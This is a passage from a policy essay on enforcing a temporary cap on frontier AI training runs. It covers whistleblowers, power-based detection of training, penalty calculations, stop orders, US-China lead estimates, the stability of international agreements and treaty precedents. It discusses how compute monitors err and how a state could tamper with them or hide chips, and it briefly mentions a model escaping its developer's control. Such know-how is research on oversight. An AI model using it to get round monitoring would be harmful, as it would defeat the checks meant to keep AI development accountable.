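A large training run needs many engineers, and any of them could report it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well and cover a wide range of claims. For example, employees can explain why the company started a job, which meters can't show. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and legal protection might be enough to enforce its minimum compute shares if penalties were sufficiently harsh, although it would prefer auditors as well.

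Anthropic's framework would require anonymous internal channels for reporting concerns, prohibit retaliation, and ban contracts that stop employees from going to the authorities. Congress might agree to something similar, since Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs of veto-proof majorities for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies.

Protection from dismissal may not be enough to get employees to report breaches, because many own shares that would lose value if the company were caught. Rewards could offset that loss. At the rates in the Senate's chip-smuggling bill, a $4 billion fine would bring a whistleblower $400 million to $1.2 billion, though a much smaller share would probably be enough. Even with rewards, a training run that lasts a month may be over before anyone reports it.

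### Telling training from inference automatically

Automatic monitoring of a chip's power use could reduce the need for people to read confidential logs, because training and inference make power use fluctuate in different ways. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe to record 930 five-second samples of the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200. The samples covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of computing unrelated to AI. Their method distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

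If that accuracy carried over to a large data centre, one reading from each of 100,000 chips would misclassify about 3,000 of them. More readings would help only if the errors were mostly random. A suspicious reading is therefore a good reason to inspect a site but weak evidence for a multibillion-dollar fine. Reinforcement learning makes classification harder because much of it looks like inference.

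*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses measurements that GPUs already produce, so companies would not have to install probes or slow down their work. The regulator would have to verify that the measurements it received were genuine. Physical monitoring can also compromise privacy. The paper cites research showing that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable can reveal the structure of the neural network it is running.

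Measuring a whole data centre's power use from outside would be simpler, but that method is less developed. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested its methods on simulated data because it had no real measurements. A government could help by asking a few operators to share power readings labelled with the work their chips were doing.

Inspectors could also make training impractical on some chips instead of trying to detect it. Training across many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data, whereas sending text answers to customers requires very little. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones. Such groups would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to a company's code. A developer that had to reserve 70 percent of its compute for customers could keep that share in these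 groups, and auditors could concentrate on the other 30 percent.

Most of the more advanced methods need years of development. One of the faster options is a secure processor that technicians could add to existing chips to check their work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, but many proposed caps would expire before then. Devices that read network traffic could measure how a company divides its compute, but the AI Futures Project warns that a crude version could compromise users' privacy. It expects embedded auditors to be enough for domestic rules, which seems right for a first cap.

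### How large must a penalty be?

A company that cares only about money will obey the cap if the penalty it expects is larger than what it would gain:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

If a breach is worth $2 billion and officials detect half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed $4 billion to deter it. This assumes that officials win every case. If courts threw out half of the cases, the penalty would have to exceed $8 billion.

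The calculation changes if officials can take away the gain, for instance by making the company delete the model before it earns anything. The company then profits only if it escapes detection:

chance of detection × penalty > chance of escaping × gain from the breach

| Chance of detection | Minimum fine if the company keeps its $2 billion gain | Minimum fine if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
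| 90% | $2.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 25% | $8 billion | $6 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $18 billion |

Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent deters breaches as much as multiplying the fine by five. Auditors cost far less than $2 billion, so hiring more of them is probably the cheapest way to strengthen a cap.

The gain from a breach is the hardest number to estimate. Executives who believe that the first company to build superintelligence will dominate the economy may value a few months' lead more than any fine a court would impose. Fines would not deter these executives, so officials would have to catch the training run early enough to stop it.

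### Fines, lost quota and stop orders

Anthropic's framework calls for civil penalties that increase with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, but it gives no percentages. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, a penalty would have to be 10 percent of revenue to reach the $4 billion in the example. The framework does not include a compute cap, so its penalties would apply to companies that fail to test models, publish a safety framework or report incidents.

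The EU AI Act also links maximum fines for developers of general-purpose models to their worldwide turnover. But the Act does not cap the size of training runs, so the Commission could fine a developer only for neglecting its duties under the Act.

Daily fines give a company a reason to stop even after it has broken the law. Senator Hawley's testing bill, which Senator Richard Blumenthal co-sponsors, includes steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A fine on a 90-day training run would have to be about $44 million a day to deter the $2 billion breach.

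A government that sets compute budgets could punish breaches by cutting a company's later budgets. If auditors detect half of all breaches, a company that exceeds its budget by 10^25 FLOP should lose more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP from later budgets. Officials would not have to work out what the breach was worth in dollars. However, the threat weakens as the cap nears its end, because fewer budgets remain to be cut. The law could address this by keeping offenders under the cap for a quarter or two after it ends for everyone else.

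The most direct remedy is an order to stop a training run, which inspectors at a monitored site could enforce by cutting the power. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the House's FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. American export restrictions interrupted access to two Anthropic models from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Both examples concern finished models, so a cap would need separate legal authority over training.

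If the run has already finished, officials could order the company to delete the model. There is some precedent. In 2021 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. But copies may survive, and deleting a model does not erase what the developers learned from training it. The company would keep some of the gain, so the fine would have to be larger than the last column of the table suggests.

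### Dissolution and prison

The bill from Sanders and Casar has by far the harshest penalties. Companies that violated or tried to circumvent its pause or its ban on superintelligence would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. MeriTalk explains that the corporate death penalty means cancelling a company's charter and forcing it to dissolve permanently.

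A penalty deters much less if officials are reluctant to use it. Suppose a company worth $300 billion expects the government to detect half of all breaches but to dissolve only one in a hundred of the offenders it catches. The expected penalty is $1.5 billion, which is too little to deter a breach that would gain the company $2 billion. A $6 billion fine that courts impose in 80 percent of detected cases would deter it, because the expected penalty is $2.4 billion.

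Officials would have good reasons to hesitate before dissolving a frontier developer. Doing so would put thousands of people out of work and cut off every customer, possibly including the armed forces. The developer's chips and researchers would probably go to its competitors, which could then advance faster once the cap ended. Judges and juries may also demand stronger evidence when the consequences are so severe, which would make a conviction less likely.

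The summary of the bill lists no penalty for companies short of dissolution. If dissolution were the only penalty, a company that had gone slightly over the limit would have little reason to stop and strong reasons to hide the breach. Graduated fines avoid this problem, and dissolution could remain available for a company that deliberately continued after a court ordered it to stop.

Prison is a more useful penalty than dissolution because it threatens the people who decide to breach the cap. Fines threaten them less because the company can pay out of revenue. Prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so they would rely more on messages, false log entries and witnesses than on power readings. Requiring a named executive to sign each quarterly compute report would make it easier to show who was responsible.

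Very harsh penalties may also never become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while more modest bills, which matched what companies were already doing, passed.

### Who would hear appeals?

The rules that apply during an appeal may matter more than who decides it. A developer that could keep training during an appeal, as Texas oil producers kept pumping, might finish its run before the hearing. A stop order should take effect at once, with a court hearing within days. Deletion of the model can wait until the appeal is over, because officials can keep a sealed copy and return it if the developer wins.

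Anthropic's framework offers several possible safeguards against agency overreach. The agency might have to sue for any remedy instead of imposing it directly. In an emergency, it could issue a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Companies could also challenge remedies through expedited review.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would put tighter limits on the government's power to halt a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. The judge could do so only if the model posed an imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological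 weapon or the model's escape from its developer's control.

A breach of a compute cap would rarely meet that test, because a training run can exceed 10^26 FLOP long before the model endangers anyone. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from halting a model's development. If the draft became law, Congress would have to make an exception before any agency could enforce a cap with stop orders.

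The draft sends all cases to one court, which would suit a cap well. Companies could not seek out a sympathetic judge, and the court could appoint its own technical experts and examine trade secrets in closed sessions. The main question would usually be how many chip-hours a company had used and for what, which is easier to settle quickly than whether a model is dangerous.

Imposing a large fine would take longer than stopping a training run. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud in its own tribunal, because the accused had a right to a jury. Companies would argue that the same applies to fines for breaking a cap. An American regulator would therefore do better to stop the run first and seek the fine at trial, which might end after the cap does. In the EU, the Commission can impose a fine itself,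 and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

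## What if rival countries do not adopt the cap?

The United States can enforce a cap on its own developers but not on Chinese ones. An American cap lasting up to about a year would probably use up much of the country's lead over China, but not all of it. A longer cap would need an agreement with China, and that agreement would become harder to keep over time because the stock of chips available for cheating would keep growing.

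### The case against slowing down alone

If American companies stop and Chinese companies continue, the Chinese companies will eventually have better models, and an authoritarian government could then control the most powerful technology in the world. The cap might not reduce the danger of losing control of AI either, since the developers who continue could be less careful than those who stop. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, puts the American lead at only six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*).

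Amodei accepts much of this reasoning and thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would seem large enough. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should widen its lead before slowing down, but nobody could say how large the lead had to be. Unless the required lead is specified, this objection rules out a cap at any time, even when slowing down would be least risky for the country.

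The AI Futures Project considers a national cap worthwhile even if China refuses to join. China might later adopt a cap for its own safety, and the United States could speed up again if Chinese companies came close to overtaking American ones. American companies also cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments' spies, so if they race ahead, China may obtain each advance soon after they make it. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security.

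### How large is the lead?

The AI Futures Project estimates the U.S. lead over China at four to eight months, and most independent estimates are similar. Epoch AI's estimate, given earlier, averages seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models on hacking tasks and found them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

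Analysts agree less about whether China is falling further behind. CAISI says the gap is widening, while an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely caught up with American ones in quality, though critics reply that good benchmark scores do not solve China's shortage of computing power (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

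A single release can also change the rankings for a few weeks. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The US lead over China may now be growing. After the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in November, Tencent said its model training would slow. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence expect the gap to widen in 2027 (The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests the gap could reach nine months.

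All of these figures measure how long ago American companies released models as good as China's best ones today. They leave out models that American companies have finished but not released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to account for those. The figures also don't measure how long China would need to reach today's American frontier if the Americans stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones.

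### What China gains from American models

The most disputed way of learning from a rival is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively and maliciously. ChinaTalk describes one campaign, attributed to Alibaba, that collected 151 million exchanges and focused on software engineering and long tasks. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation.

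Followers can also read about methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist saving energy by riding behind the leader.

The think tank IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories recover about half of that lead, or six and a half months. This estimate is much less certain, because it relies on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

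The advantage in compute also suggests that the United States would lose less of its lead under a partial cap than under a full pause. Suppose that laboratories in both countries spend half of their compute on research. If an American law cut that share to 5 percent, the American advantage in research compute would fall from 16-fold to 1.6-fold, and American companies would still do somewhat more research than Chinese ones. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on compute would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

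A cap would not undo what Chinese developers have already learned from distilling American models. CNAS (2026) warns that each generation they distill gives them lasting gains, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. American companies are getting better at preventing distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, Chinese developers will lose much of the help they get from distillation, with or without a cap.

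### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year. The estimates may differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether Chinese developers would slow down once they had nothing new to copy.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader:

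follower's speed = own research + (δ × gap)

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. When the leader stops, each month of copying closes a smaller amount, because there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research stays constant, the time it needs is:

catch-up time = (1 ÷ δ) × ln[1 + (δ × gap ÷ own research)]

If a follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up, copying must account for about 80 percent of its progress at the start. The follower slows to 60 percent of its original speed once it has closed half of the gap, and to 20 percent just before it catches up. A follower that copied nothing would keep its original speed and catch up in six months.

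Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much copying they would imply, so the model is not an independent check on either number.

A rival that keeps racing also changes which domestic rules look best. Gan assumes an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries develop AI at full speed, based largely on the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures. A 12-month American pause, with safety research continuing, would reduce this to 29 percent, and limiting capability research to 5 percent of compute while reserving 25 percent for safety would reduce it to 41 percent. But a ceiling on monthly risk, the type of rule the AI Futures Project prefers in the long run, would raise it to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, so the follower gets close at the most dangerous stage.

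These reductions hold only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If both countries' programmes run to completion, the 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. In that case, an American cap achieves little unless China also becomes safer.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

In Gan's version of an agreement, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. Each would still gain by secretly continuing. The model gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it gets away with a secret advance. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of discovery reaches about 32 percent:

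(0.32 × 1.0) + (0.68 × 3.2) ≈ 2.5

The leader has to discover the follower's secret programme before the follower catches up. If the programme starts when the pause does, the leader has 12 months. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a programme that starts later closes the same capability gap faster. The follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up if it started after one year of pausing, and only 5.7 months if it started after two.

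A shorter deadline requires more intensive monitoring, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. At the monitoring cost that Gan assumes, both are willing to pay as long as the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond, which it does until month 18.9.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
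| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement does not fail at month 31.8, because the example assumes a 36-month pause and a party that starts cheating after month 31.8 does not have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

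The payoffs and monitoring costs are assumptions, so these dates are not forecasts. If the assumed risks are replaced with those from Gan's own full-speed scenario, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, an open race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even if the follower cheated. The follower would know this, so the threat of a restart would not deter it.

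The 32 percent standard is also weak. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A government that wanted to keep the chance of successful cheating below 10 percent would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Security officials would probably ask for a limit closer to 10 percent.

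In the model, the deadline shrinks only because compute grows, so a freeze on new chips would hold the follower's catch-up time at 12 months. This is another reason to limit chip deliveries during a long pause.

### Checking another government

The detection methods that would work on American companies are less reliable against a government that wants to cheat. A state can order its intelligence services to tamper with monitoring devices, and it can imprison whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the code in order to re-run a sample of training jobs.

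*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on ordinary data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build the equipment. The AI Futures Project says that without that preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while.

Military sites are harder to monitor. Each country would need to know that the other was not training a frontier model on a military base, even though an agreement on training does not require anyone to inspect weapons. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's monitoring costs leave out this harm, so the model may make agreement look easier than it is.

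An agreement could let each military keep a limited number of chips away from inspectors. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 5,000 H100s would take about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so they could not exceed a one-year cap set at that level. Each country would still need to know that the other had no more than 5,000 uninspected chips. American officials could not learn this from Nvidia's sales records if the chips came from Huawei, so both countries would have to open their chip factories to inspection.

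### AI 2040 and the destruction of compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a much longer agreement. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and put them all in data centres that both sides can audit. The agreement is meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The pause would start when AI reaches about the level of top human experts, so it would not stop anyone from training today's models.

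According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. The remaining 1 percent would have been about 200,000 H100s at the end of 2025, enough for two training runs of the size in the earlier example. A secret project with that many chips could not keep up with open projects running at full speed, but it would not need to during a complete pause, because the open projects would have stopped.

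A five-year pause would also create a very large compute overhang. Even if the number of chips only doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold over those five years. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the agreement collapsed, this could cause an explosion in AI capabilities that would not have happened otherwise.

*AI 2040* proposes dealing with this through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If one country broke the agreement, the other could stop sending messages and destroy its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's own territory.

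The threat would discourage cheating, and carrying it out would remove much of the compute that a new race would use. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the threat could make a crisis more dangerous. A government that feared an attack on its data centres might strike first, or a false alarm might lead to the destruction of both countries' chips. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because each side can still retaliate after an attack, whereas these data centres would be easy to destroy. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations without addressing whether their governments would agree.

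The destruction scheme would be far more trouble than it was worth for a cap of about a year, because building the data centres would take longer than the cap would last, and governments could limit the smaller amount of stored compute by lifting the cap in stages.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Rival powers have accepted temporary limits on important weapons before. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty to end a race to build battleships. They agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years and to scrap many they already had or were building. The treaty limited total battleship tonnage to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

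Under the treaty, governments reported the size of new ships to one another, with no inspectors to check. A major breach would have been hard to hide for long, because a battleship took years to build in a large shipyard. A training run takes months and looks from the outside much like any other use of a data centre, so an AI agreement would need far more intrusive checks.

The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships largely held, but competition moved to cruisers. The treaty restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns without limiting how many a country could build. Navies soon began building close to that maximum, and Japan alone completed twelve heavy cruisers between 1926 and 1932. Talks to limit cruiser numbers failed in 1927. The United States, Britain and Japan did not agree on limits until 1930, when they also extended the pause in battleship construction to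 the end of 1936. A cap on single training runs would similarly leave countries free to compete by running more experiments and training many smaller models.

The ratios caused more lasting trouble. Japan's negotiators had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and accepted 60, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. Many Japanese naval officers still considered the ratio humiliating, and they gained influence in the early 1930s. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty.

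After the treaty expired, Japan began building the *Yamato* in November 1937, hidden behind screens. The ship was nearly twice the treaty's maximum size. The two years' notice had given the other navies time to plan their own battleships, but also Japanese engineers time to finish the design.

A quota that preserved today's ratio of about 16 to 1 in AI compute would be much harder for China to accept than the five-to-three naval ratio was for Japan. The United States would have to offer something in return, perhaps looser export controls, or agree to the same absolute limit for both countries.

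### The nuclear test moratorium

The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 is closer to a temporary training cap because it stopped the development of new weapons but let countries keep the ones they had. The United States and Britain offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October 1958, while they negotiated a permanent ban with the Soviet Union. All three countries hurried to finish their tests before the deadline, and the United States carried out 37 in the last seven weeks. The last Soviet test was on 3 November, and after that none of the three exploded a nuclear weapon for almost three years.

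They managed this without a treaty or inspections, because instruments in other countries could detect most large explosions. Some weapons research continued within the limits. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, ran about 35 experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. AI researchers could similarly test ideas on models far too small to fall under the cap.

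France had not joined the nuclear testing moratorium and tested its first bomb in February 1960. The countries that had joined did not immediately resume testing, so an agreement can survive an outsider that is far enough behind. This is somewhat encouraging for a cap on AI training, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest developer outside the United States and China would need a couple of years to catch up.

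The nuclear testing moratorium ended abruptly at the end of August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It had prepared in secret, and between 1 September and early November it carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States managed a small underground test within two weeks but needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. A country that joined an AI pause would want to keep its teams and data centres ready to restart, although this would also make it easier for that country to break the agreement.

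The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a lasting treaty on nuclear testing in 1963. They could not agree on how many inspections to allow on one another's territory, so they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground testing legal. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on very large data centres, which satellites can see, but that limit would not restrict training on existing chips.
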